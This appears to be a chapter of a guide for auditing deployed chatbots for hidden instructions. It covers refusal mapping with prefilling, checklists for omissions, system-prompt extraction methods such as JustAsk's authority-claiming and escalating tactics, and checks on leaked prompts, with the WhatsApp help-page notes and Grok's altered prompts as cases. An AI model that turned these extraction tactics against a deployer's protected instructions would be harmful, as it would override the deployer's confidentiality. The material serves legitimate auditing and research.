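All of these tests depend on someone choosing the right questions. Rager and colleagues automated that step with the *Iterated Prefill Crawler*. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The crawler asks about "a sensitive topic" and starts the answer with something like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model then tends to complete the list, and the crawler uses the listed topics as starting points for more lists.

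A model that has to complete a list may make up entries. The crawler therefore has the model write six requests about each new topic, then submits them without the prefilled opening. A topic counts as forbidden if the model fails to cooperate with at least half of the requests.

Rager and colleagues tried this on Tulu-3, whose developers have published its safety training data, so the right answers were known. In up to 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the 36 topics that the model was trained to refuse, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics, without prefilling, found 28 and took fewer prompts. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, direct questions failed to reveal the topics that are sensitive in China, but the crawler found many of them, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. DeepSeek had made this model by further training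 Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which discussed those topics freely, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training.

Most companies' APIs did not allow prefilling when Rager and colleagues wrote their paper, and a support chat window like Larkmoor's wouldn't either. An auditor using such a window can still ask the model directly for a list of topics it refuses, then test each one. Either way, the crawl finds only topics the model refuses and doesn't show whether anyone intended those refusals.

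### Refusals without a hidden instruction, and instructions without refusals

The search company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship. Before compression, the retrained model answered the Chinese political questions that Rager and colleagues tried. But Perplexity's API used a version whose weights had been compressed to save computing power, and that version again refused many of them. Perplexity fixed the problem in April 2025. Someone who had tested only the API could have wrongly accused the company of censoring those questions on purpose.

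Overcautious safety training can also produce refusals that look politically motivated. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in another real country. The models may have been more cautious because organising a protest in China can be dangerous for the user. This seems more likely than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all protecting the Chinese government.

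Some apparent refusals are due to ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that its count of refusals about political figures included some answers in which the model said it didn't know the person. Pan and Xu's method has the same weakness, because it counted short answers containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals. An auditor can test for ignorance by asking in another way. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models only to classify the political requests, three of the four always did so, and they correctly classified 95.2% of the purely critical ones as not trying to organise anyone. So the models' refusals to help with mere criticism were not due to confusing it with organising.

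Citizen Lab solved a similar problem with search engines, where an empty page could mean either censorship or a lack of results. It searched Bing for pages containing either "microsoft" or the suspect phrase. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft", so if Bing returned nothing, it must have been censoring the phrase. Larkmoor's auditor could similarly ask for the company's opening hours and mention the county court in passing. If the chatbot then doesn't give the opening hours, the cause isn't a lack of information.

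A legal duty can explain a refusal and also be the reason for a hidden rule. Chinese law requires companies to keep certain political content out of their AI services and to register the services before launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had registered by November 2025. A company could comply through training, an instruction or a filter, so an auditor can't tell from the law which of these caused a refusal. But the law is relevant to what the auditor says about the company's motives. Among Pan and Xu's Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. But it came out of academic research, which could also explain why it refused less.

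A careful deployer would avoid refusals altogether. Under Larkmoor's suspected instruction about the regulator, the chatbot could still give a long and friendly answer about everything else. Companies have switched from open to silent censorship before. *Missing Links* describes a 2014 project that found 693 search terms for which Weibo openly announced that it was censoring the results. A few months later, most of the announcements were gone, but the searches still returned nothing. Refusal mapping would also miss an instruction that makes answers worse without withholding them. Political trigger words seem to have had this effect on DeepSeek's code, as a later section discusses.

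### Counting what an answer leaves out

Most customers would not notice that an answer left out the regulator, because they would need to know about it already. Auditors have the same problem unless they decide beforehand what a complete answer should contain.

Omissions are easiest to detect in translations because the original text shows everything the translation should contain. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone* describes software that uses the original to detect passages missing from Chinese editions of foreign books. A study recovered 11,634 censorship rules from five translation services, and Lantern reports that only Alibaba notified users of the censorship.

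To grade answers to questions, Pan and Xu listed the key facts that a correct answer had to include. An answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested, so a career summary that omitted her arrest would fail. Answers failed in three ways. Some disputed the question, as when a model said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, as when a description of Chinese internet policy left out the Great Firewall. Others were invented. One model called the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

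This evidence is weaker than the evidence from refusals. The failure rates were 8 to 22% for the Chinese models and 6 to 10% for the GPT models, so the ranges overlapped, and the scoring agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time. A model might also have invented its answer about Liu because it knew too little about him. Models can also leave out facts without being instructed to, because those facts were rare in their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) links state-controlled media in training data to what models say, and reports that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English.

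Larkmoor's auditor could list five things that a customer with an unresolved complaint should learn: how to get a refund, how to escalate the complaint, how long the company has to reply, when the customer can cancel, and how to contact the regulator. The auditor suspects the chatbot of withholding the last one, and the other four serve as controls. Suppose that mentioning a lawyer instead of a sister reduces the share of answers that name the regulator from 80% to 30%, while the average for the other four facts falls only from 75% to 70%. Then the chatbot is leaving out the regulator in particular. If all five had fallen by about 50 points, the chatbot would just be giving these customers shorter answers, which could also be unfair but would suggest a different rule.

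The auditor can draw the list from the company's published policies and the regulator's guidance. Answers from reference models can supply facts the auditor hasn't thought of. If three other models mention a deadline for complaints and Larkmoor's chatbot never does, the deadline belongs on the list for the next round of tests, which should use new messages.

Software can also detect censored text without a checklist. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* presents a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports evidence of bias in every model tested. That is accurate enough to compare large groups of answers, but not to accuse a company based on a single answer. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were sanitised and the classifier misjudged 9% of both sanitised and unsanitised answers, nearly half of the answers it flagged would be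 unsanitised.

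## Recovering the text of a system prompt

So far, Larkmoor's auditor has inferred a rule from the chatbot's answers. Finding the rule in the system prompt would be much stronger evidence that the company wrote it. *Prompt extraction* means getting a deployed model to reveal its system prompt, or reconstructing the prompt from ordinary answers. Both approaches have recovered real instructions, but both can produce convincing text that nobody at the company wrote.

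### The words on the signs

One early success involved OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced that the generator would show people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. A new technique would apply "at the system level" whenever a request described a person without giving a race or gender. The announcement didn't explain the technique, so users could have assumed that OpenAI had corrected the model itself or improved how it sampled images, as Offert and Phan point out in *A Sign That Spells* (2022).

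Andy Baio asked DALL·E 2 for a sign but left out what it should say. Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. One of Zhang's unfinished requests produced a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK", and another produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". The service had probably added these words to the end of the requests, where they completed the unfinished sentences.

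This was good evidence because other explanations were weak. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely include coherent text unless the request contains it. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" requests by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version of the model, mentions changing prompts to add details about gender and race.

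The signs showed which words the service had added, but the information about when it added them and how it chose them came from OpenAI. Extraction was also unusually easy here, because the hidden text was only a word or two long and the model copied it into the picture. A chatbot's system prompt can run to thousands of words, and the chatbot may summarise it, leave parts out or make some up.

### Asking for the instructions

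The direct approach is to get the chatbot to repeat its instructions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated this with a program called JustAsk and tried it on 41 commercial models. A coding agent chooses from 28 hand-written tactics, of which 14 use a single message and 14 a longer conversation. The tactics include asking the model to reflect on itself, claiming some authority, requesting an unusual format, and starting with small questions that gradually become more intrusive. To decide what to try next, the agent gives each tactic the score

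*r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *r* is the tactic's success rate so far, *N* is the total number of attempts and *n* is the number of attempts with that tactic. The second term favours tactics that the agent has rarely tried. Each model gets at most 20 attempts.

When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its system prompt, it answered in full. Its subagents, which handle narrower jobs such as searching files, refused at first, but Claude Code got their prompts by using JustAsk's tactics. Others had already recovered one subagent's actual prompt by decompiling the software Anthropic distributes. The prompt Claude Code obtained from that subagent had a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the decompiled one, and both contained the same strict ban on creating, modifying or deleting files.

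For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no true system prompt to compare with the extracted text, so they measured how consistent the answers were. They used software to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. They scored the similarity between repeated answers to the same tactic and between answers to different tactics, then averaged the two scores. An average of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

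All 41 models passed, and 33 of them needed only a single request. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it would reduce the number of successes to 37 at 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85. Only one model, Grok, gave its instructions word for word. The extraction produced detailed rules for 12 others. For the remaining 28, it produced little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

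### What consistent answers prove

Consistent answers about a model's instructions could come from its training rather than from a system prompt. Most companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model with no system prompt could pass the consistency test by listing these principles every time someone asks for its instructions.

This may have happened in the JustAsk study, which reached the models through an API. Anthropic's app prompt doesn't apply there, so Claude Opus 4.5 may not have had a system prompt. In the first attempt, Claude shared some principles but denied having a document it could quote. The attempt still counted as a success because its consistency score was 0.874.

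Another reason for doubt is that 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. A system prompt that named the developer would probably have prevented this mistake, so the answers more likely came from training, which may have included text written by other companies' models. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on which tactic JustAsk used. It also passed the consistency test, with a score of (0.851 + 0.689)/2 = 0.770. The test is therefore too lenient to establish that a company wrote a particular sentence.

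Zheng and colleagues checked some extractions against known prompts. The text from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt published by its developer, xAI. For two coding tools whose source code is public, the similarities were 0.87 (Google's Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (OpenAI's Codex CLI). In controlled tests, the correlation between consistency and similarity to the true prompt was 0.94, so when a model has a system prompt, more consistent answers tend to be more accurate. This correlation doesn't establish what high consistency means when a model may have no system prompt, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy.

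Another useful check would be to compare extractions from different models. If the text from Claude resembled the text from Gemini about as much as it resembled a second text from Claude, the consistency score would mostly measure what AI companies have in common.

### Long prompts and agents

The prompts that matter most to an auditor are often the hardest to extract. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from persona descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of about 4,000 tokens, some of them from public collections of leaked prompts. An existing extraction method did gradually worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when software passed on only the model's final answer, without its reasoning and tool use, as many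 products do.

Li and colleagues then built a stronger method, ExtraHerO, which starts from a template of typical sections and fills them in one at a time. They measured the share of a prompt's key terms, such as tool names and limits on the model's behaviour, that each method recovered. ExtraHerO recovered 31% on average, compared with 20% for the best older method, but its results varied greatly between prompts. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, the older methods usually recovered none. ExtraHerO recovered 77% for one agent but only 4% for another, whose prompt was full of long tool descriptions.

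A system prompt can also tell the model to keep the prompt secret. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple request for confidentiality reduced the similarity between extracted and true prompts by only 6%, but results from Li and colleagues suggest that such requests matter more than that figure implies. When they added a confidentiality instruction, ExtraHerO's similarity score fell modestly, from 81 to 73 out of 100, but the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The extracted text was still about the right subject but had lost most of the specific details. The share of key terms is therefore the more useful measure for an auditor looking for one specific rule.

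Some similarity scores can be high even when two instructions have opposite meanings. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to look at the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. They compared it with a version that tells the agent to refuse to do both, and with a correct version that is worded and formatted differently. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, the reversed instruction scored 84 out of 100 and the correct one scored 27. For Larkmoor's auditor, such a measure would rate "always name the regulator" and "never name the regulator" as almost a perfect match.

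### Working backwards from ordinary answers

A chatbot's system prompt affects its ordinary answers, so an auditor can also train a second model to infer the prompt from those answers, without asking about instructions. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), introduced one such method, output2prompt.

To train it, they needed many system prompts and the answers each one produced. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They used 25,000 of these prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

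They then ran each prompt on GPT-3.5 and collected 64 short answers, 16 to each of four harmless requests. The requests asked the chatbot to describe itself, suggest questions for users to ask, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT.

The 64 answers are the input to a small language model with 222 million parameters, which learns to write the system prompt that produced them. In symbols, training adjusts the model to increase

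*p*(*x* | *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*₆₄),

the probability of the true prompt *x* given the answers *y*. The model reads each answer separately before combining them, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of answers and not to its square. Training took four hours on one graphics processor. After that, the auditor collects 64 answers from an unfamiliar chatbot, feeds them in and gets a proposed system prompt of about 200 tokens.

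Zhang and colleagues scored the results by comparing embeddings, measuring shared word sequences with BLEU (which runs from 0 to 100), and asking GPT-4o whether the true and reconstructed prompts would probably produce similar answers. GPT-4o answered yes for 99% of the synthetic prompts but only 66% of the real prompts from the GPT Store. The reconstructed wording was much less accurate, with BLEU scores of 37 for the synthetic prompts and 6 for the real ones.

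The output2prompt method is now mainly of historical interest. When Li and colleagues tried it on their 150 prompts, it recovered 0.3% of the key terms. One reason is that its output stays close to 200 tokens whatever the length of the original. In the 2024 tests, prompts averaging 433 tokens produced reconstructions averaging 204. Their embedding similarity was still 97.4 out of 100, nearly the same as for prompts of about 200 tokens, so the score barely changed when more than half of the text was missing.

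A method that relies on answers to ordinary prompts will also miss instructions that those prompts never trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", when it becomes a futurist. Without a prompt containing that keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian's instructions. It would miss a rule about lawyers at Larkmoor for the same reason.

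### Different instructions, same behaviour

In *Uncovering Prompt Elements* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues tried to write a new prompt that would make a model behave as it does under the hidden one, rather than recover the hidden text. They call this *prompt cloning*. They studied 170 published system prompts and found that these tend to contain the same elements, such as a role, a tone, a goal, steps and constraints. For each element, they wrote harmless questions whose answers should reveal it. For example, asking a baking chatbot why it is so cheerful might lead it to describe its tone.

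The software splits the answers into sentences, groups those with similar meanings and keeps the longest sentence from each group. These sentences become the first draft of the cloned prompt. The software then asks the target chatbot and a model running the clone the same questions. A language model suggests changes to the clone, and the software keeps a change only if it makes the answers more similar.

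Qian and colleagues tested the clones on 282 questions that the target chatbots answered differently from a model without a system prompt. The median similarity to the target's answers was 0.68 with no system prompt, 0.74 with the first draft and 0.76 after the revisions. The clones therefore improved on having no prompt by only 0.08, about a quarter of the gap between 0.68 and a perfect score of 1. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because even the true prompt produces different answers each time.

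The study also shows why even a perfect clone wouldn't settle what the original says. Qian and colleagues wrote two prompts for a chatbot that makes prose more formal, with the same meaning but different wording, and both produced very similar answers. For Larkmoor, any of these instructions might make the chatbot leave out the regulator:

- "Do not name the regulator to customers who mention a lawyer."
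- "If a customer mentions a lawyer, discuss only Larkmoor's own complaints process."
- "Refer all questions about legal disputes to the customer's lawyer."

The first instruction is a deliberate order to withhold information. The third might come from a cautious employee who didn't want the chatbot to give legal advice and forgot about the complaints policy. An auditor who reconstructed the first from the chatbot's behaviour and published it as Larkmoor's could be accusing the company of something it hadn't done.

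### Do two chatbots run the same prompt?

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether a system prompt has changed or whether two products share it. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a program to judge from two conversations whether both came from the same model with the same system prompt. They call this *fingerprinting*. A "detective" model held ordinary conversations with the chatbots on topics such as customer support and negotiation. The researchers trained the program on conversations with 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. When a pair of conversations came from different chatbots, the chatbots used the same underlying model and discussed the same topic, so only their system prompts differed.

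Given one pair of conversations from the same chatbot and one pair from different chatbots, the program rated the same-chatbot pair as more likely to match 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations per chatbot, this rose to 94%. At a setting that wrongly matched 7.3% of pairs from different chatbots, the program correctly matched 76% of pairs from the same chatbot. With one conversation per chatbot, it correctly matched 37% and made slightly more false matches.

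The errors matter if an auditor uses the program to watch for changes, because at that setting it would report a change in an unchanged chatbot 24% of the time. If Larkmoor never edited its system prompt and the auditor compared the chatbot with the previous week's version every week for a year, about 12 of the 52 comparisons would be false alarms. A stricter rule for announcing a change would reduce the false alarms but miss more real changes.

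The program also worked on five real airline chatbots after White and colleagues had removed the airlines' names and changed the destinations. It ranked matching pairs above non-matching ones 87% of the time, and 93% when it combined more evidence. However, the researchers didn't know the airlines' system prompts or models, so the program may have been detecting differences between models, which is much easier than detecting differences between prompts. In a separate test, software identified with 98% accuracy which of six models it was querying.

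Small changes to a prompt are harder to detect. Even a program trained on conversations with both versions of a prompt could tell the original from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time, but from a short summary nearly 99% of the time. If Larkmoor added one sentence about lawyers, the program would probably miss it unless the conversations mentioned a lawyer.

### Checking a recovered prompt

Suppose Larkmoor's chatbot does produce what looks like its system prompt, with a line telling it not to name the regulator to customers who mention a lawyer. The auditor then has to consider four ways the text could be wrong.

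The model may have invented some of the recovered text. In one test by Li and colleagues, the true prompt was for a warehouse chatbot with three tools and a rule about products with fewer than ten units in stock. ExtraHerO recovered all of this and scored 100% for key terms. But its text also included instructions to consider seasonality, supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which were not in the true prompt. These additions didn't lower the score, which counts only the key terms a method recovers. Templates make invention more likely, because a model that has to fill in a section on "legal rules" may make up rules to put there.

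The model may also have paraphrased the prompt. Paraphrasing does little harm if the auditor wants to know what a chatbot is for, but it could easily turn an instruction to "avoid legal advice" into one to "avoid legal information". Parts may be missing as well, particularly tool descriptions and text that the software adds only in certain situations. The model may also present something from its training as an instruction, as the models that named the wrong developer probably did.

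Asking again in new sessions helps to expose text the model has invented. Within one conversation, a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, and ExtraHerO uses this tendency by building each question on the text it has recovered so far. Ten repetitions in one chat are therefore much weaker evidence than the same line from ten new chats. The auditor should also vary the questions, for example by using another language, requesting another format or asking about separate parts of the prompt. None of the questions should mention lawyers or the regulator, because the model might repeat the auditor's suspicion.

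But these checks can't rule out a memory from training, which could appear in every session and by every route. For that, the auditor needs to send the same questions to the same model without Larkmoor's system prompt. The results might look like this:

| Recovered line | Larkmoor, same question (10 sessions) | Larkmoor, other routes (10 sessions) | Same model, no system prompt (10 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
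| Be helpful and honest | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Offer a £10 credit before discussing a refund | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Do not discuss competitors | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Do not name the regulator if the customer mentions a lawyer | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The auditor should discard the line about being helpful and honest, because the model also produces it without Larkmoor's prompt. The model probably invented the line about competitors. The lines about the credit and the regulator are specific, different methods elicit them, and they disappear without Larkmoor's prompt. So both probably reflect something in the text the chatbot receives, although the actual wording may differ.

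The auditor can estimate how reliable the method is by trying it on a control system that runs the same model with a prompt the auditor wrote. This prompt should be about as long as Larkmoor's is likely to be, include a request for confidentiality and contain some rules that apply only after a trigger. If the prompt has 20 rules and the method returns 16, of which 12 are real and four invented, the method has found 60% of the rules, and 75% of the rules it returned are real. If it works about as well on Larkmoor's chatbot, the absence of a rule about lawyers from the recovered text would be weak evidence that the prompt has no such rule, because the method would miss 40% of the rules. It would probably miss a larger share of the rules that depend on a trigger.

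The control prompt should not include anything about the regulator. If the method still returns a rule against naming it, the auditor's questions are probably suggesting the rule, and the line recovered from Larkmoor's chatbot loses most of its value as evidence. If the line passes this check too, the auditor can search for it in public collections of leaked prompts, and run it on the same model to see whether the answers stop naming the regulator.

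## Checking leaked and published instructions

Suppose Larkmoor's auditor searches public collections of leaked prompts and finds a file called "Larkmoor support assistant". It contains the same line the auditor recovered from the chatbot, about not naming the regulator to customers who mention a lawyer. The file doesn't confirm that the chatbot was given this instruction, because anyone could have uploaded it, and even a genuine file may be a draft that Larkmoor never used.

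Such a file is a *leaked artifact*, meaning a document, code fragment or prompt text that became public without the deployer meaning to publish it. Before relying on one, the auditor should ask five questions:

1. Is it authentic? Somebody could have forged the file, or a chatbot could have invented the text when a user tried to extract its prompt.
2. Is it complete? The next line might make an exception for customers who ask how to complain.
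3. Was it in force? Larkmoor could have dropped the rule months ago, or tried it only on a test version.
4. Did the model obey it?
5. Who authorised it? The managing director could have ordered the rule, or one employee could have added it without telling anyone.

Doing the tests in this order saves work, since there is no need to find out who authorised a document if it is forged. But a document can pass some of the tests and fail others. The anti-immigration prompt from the first section, for example, was authentic and in force but had hardly any effect.

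A chatbot behaving as a document says it should is weak evidence that the document is authentic if people already knew about the behaviour, because a forger could have written the document to fit. A better test is whether the chatbot follows a rule in the document that nobody has noticed yet. For example, if the document includes an instruction to offer a free router to anyone who mentions moving house, and the chatbot does so, a forger is very unlikely to have guessed that rule.

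### The hidden notes in WhatsApp's help pages

A real case from October 2026 closely resembles Larkmoor's. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has a support chatbot and several hundred public help pages. On 8 October, a company called Redact noticed that the code of some of these pages contained text that never appeared on the screen. Its founder, Saltman, describes how Redact then read and saved all 545 pages that the help centre links to. It found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the pages. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the text was near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", where "LLM" stands for large language model.

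One of the blocks was on the page about deleting an account. Users can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so people who have lost either one cannot delete their accounts themselves. According to the visible text, WhatsApp generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. The hidden text repeated the waiting periods and added three orders. The first was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other two barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and from recommending the use of another phone.

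Another block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned legal action, lawyers or courts. The chatbot was not to quote WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or cite privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It was also not to say whether WhatsApp was responsible for any damages, so the rule also barred it from defending the company. The block ended with a referral to a qualified legal professional.

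WhatsApp discloses more in its privacy policy for Europe. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) quotes the policy's statement that users may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent authority. An auditor can use this statement as a standard, as with Larkmoor's complaints policy. The conflict over deletion is less clear, because the policy gives users a right to request erasure of their information, while the hidden text only kept the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete an account manually.

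The notes were almost certainly authentic. The Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, has a copy of the deletion page from 9 October that contains the hidden text and one from 18 October that doesn't. The Archive fetched the page directly from WhatsApp, so Redact could not have added the text. The technology magazine WIRED also investigated, and InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the coverage, reports that journalists checked the code of the archived pages themselves and found the instructions. WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, confirmed to WIRED that the notes were instructions for the support chatbot and said that a bug, since fixed, had made them visible.

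Redact sells software that deletes people's old posts and messages, so it benefits when people worry about their data. This hardly affects whether the blocks are authentic, given the archived copies and WhatsApp's own confirmation, but it is a reason to look at the blocks that Redact did not put at the top of its post. Most of them were routine, as Saltman acknowledges, such as notes that distinguished easily confused terms or described paid plans. *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas* (Fonseca, 2026) mentions one about treating a user's remark about being deaf as background, not as a request for support. Another protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest entering a false age. A few, though, resembled the two controversial blocks. A note on the page about deactivated accounts called waiting "the ONLY correct answer" for users who had lost their number.

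### What the WhatsApp notes left open

The 102 blocks are probably not all of the chatbot's instructions. They look like text attached to help pages, which the software retrieves when they are relevant to a user's question. The chatbot presumably also has an unpublished system prompt, which could contain a separate rule to tell European users where to complain. The published wording is also ambiguous. The ban on recommending regulators follows a sentence about users who have lost their phone or number, so it could apply only to them or to everyone who asks about deleting an account.

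It is also unclear how long the notes were in use. Redact saw them on 8 October and again on the evening of 15 October, but by early on 18 October they were gone from all 80 pages. According to Fonseca, WhatsApp did not say how long they had been visible or whether other companies' chatbots could read them. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) reports Redact's finding that WhatsApp's server also sent the blocks to Google's and Bing's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. Another company's AI could therefore have read an instruction meant for WhatsApp's.

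Removing the notes from the pages may not have changed the chatbot. WhatsApp said the bug was that the public could see the instructions, so the chatbot may still receive them some other way. Redact found no hidden notes on 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages, but we can't infer much from this, because Meta's other chatbots may have similar instructions that no bug has exposed.

Nobody knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions. As The Hacker News points out, Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers. A test would have been fairly easy during the week when the notes were known to be on the pages. The tester could have told the chatbot about a blocked account, mentioned either a sister or a lawyer, and asked which law gives Europeans a right to see their data. If the chatbot named the GDPR after "sister" and avoided it after "lawyer", it was probably following the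 note. Testing now would be much less informative, because WhatsApp could have changed the instructions since. KIberblick reports that the blocks disappeared after WIRED contacted the company. An auditor who finds a document like this should therefore archive it, then test the chatbot, before asking the company for comment.

WhatsApp did not disown the notes. Breckman said the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a sensible reason for most of the block about lawyers, since a company wouldn't want a chatbot assessing lawsuits against it, but a poor one for the other block. KIberblick objects that telling someone a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy does that. Still, an employee asked to keep the chatbot away from legal matters could easily have written too broad a ban. The notes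 don't establish that anyone at WhatsApp wanted fewer complaints to reach regulators, but the company's explanation doesn't rule it out.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

When similar questions came up about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, xAI blamed the changes on people acting without permission.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them inspect, had a new line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed both the change and its effect on Grok's answers. So the line was authentic and in use, and Grok followed it at least partly. Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed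 it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". When Fortune asked Grok about Musk, it answered that he amplifies disinformation.

The only evidence outsiders have of who authorised the line is xAI's own account, given in social media posts. Because the line favoured the company's owner, they had good reason to want stronger evidence, such as a log of who wrote and approved the change. xAI's account is more believable because the prompt was visible, and executives trying to hide such an order would be unlikely to put it there. Even so, a company's controls are weak if one employee can change what a chatbot tells all its users about the owner.

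In May 2025, the strange behaviour came first. For several hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes examples collected by WIRED, including questions about the streaming service HBO Max and a baseball player's salary. Then the replies stopped, and somebody deleted many of them. (Anyone who wanted to study them later would have needed saved copies.)

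The sudden start and end pointed to the system prompt, because a company can edit text in minutes while retraining a model takes much longer. Two computer scientists suggested the same explanation to 404 Media. Grok also told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that xAI had changed its instructions, and gave her what it said was the new text. Platformer warns against trusting this, since chatbots make things up. By then Grok could also have been repeating theories it had found on X.

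More than a day later, xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review. The announcement confirmed that there had been an instruction and roughly when it took effect, but xAI did not name the topic or the person, or quote the instruction.

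It is hard to tell what the instruction's author wanted without seeing the wording. Presumably nobody intended Grok to discuss South Africa when asked about baseball. The author may have meant the instruction only for questions about South Africa but worded it so badly that Grok applied it everywhere. In one reply that Platformer quotes, Grok called the claim "highly debated" before listing arguments for it, rather than simply endorsing it.

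The word "unauthorized" means that the change broke xAI's rules. A junior or senior employee could have done that, so the word doesn't identify the author either. Platformer notes that Musk often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white South Africans. That is a reason to ask who made the change, but not evidence that Musk did.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. A public history of the prompt lets outsiders compare the date of an edit with the date of a change in behaviour. It won't explain every change, since Grok later began searching for Musk's views without an explicit instruction to do so, as the next section describes.

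### Leaked prompts from 88 products

Single scandals don't show how common such instructions are. To find out, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*AISPA*, 2026) read the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. They took the prompts from six public GitHub collections, which contain both leaked prompts and ones that companies disclosed.

They checked authenticity in two ways. First, they asked the collections' maintainers how they decide what to include. The maintainers said they extract each prompt several times in separate chats, to make sure the model isn't inventing it, and check that the text is plausible for the product. This helps, but as the previous section explained, text a model learned in training can also come out the same way every time.

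Lin and colleagues also looked for each product in the other five collections and measured how much the texts overlapped:

overlap = 2 × matched characters / (length of one text + length of the other).

A second copy of the prompt was found for 50 of the 88 products. The two copies overlapped by more than 70% for 22 of these, and eight pairs were nearly identical. For the other 38 products, the only evidence was the maintainers' assurances. So three quarters of the prompts had no close match elsewhere.

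A prompt can be real even if two collections' copies of it have a low overlap. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had about 102,000 characters, and another's had about 237,000 because it included full descriptions of the tools. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, the overlap could be at most 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or about 60%. A high overlap doesn't prove that a prompt is real, because two collections run by different people may have copied the same post. An auditor should find out where each text came from before counting them as two sources.

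To classify the instructions, Lin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 mark passages that seemed to protect users or work against them, on eight dimensions such as truthfulness, privacy and respect for the user's choices. Six trained people then checked Claude's suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed. The final dataset has 2,420 entries, of which 2,346 are protective and 74 problematic. An entry is one passage judged on one dimension, so the same passage can count more than once, and the entries come from 1,818 different passages. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions and doesn't explain the difference.)

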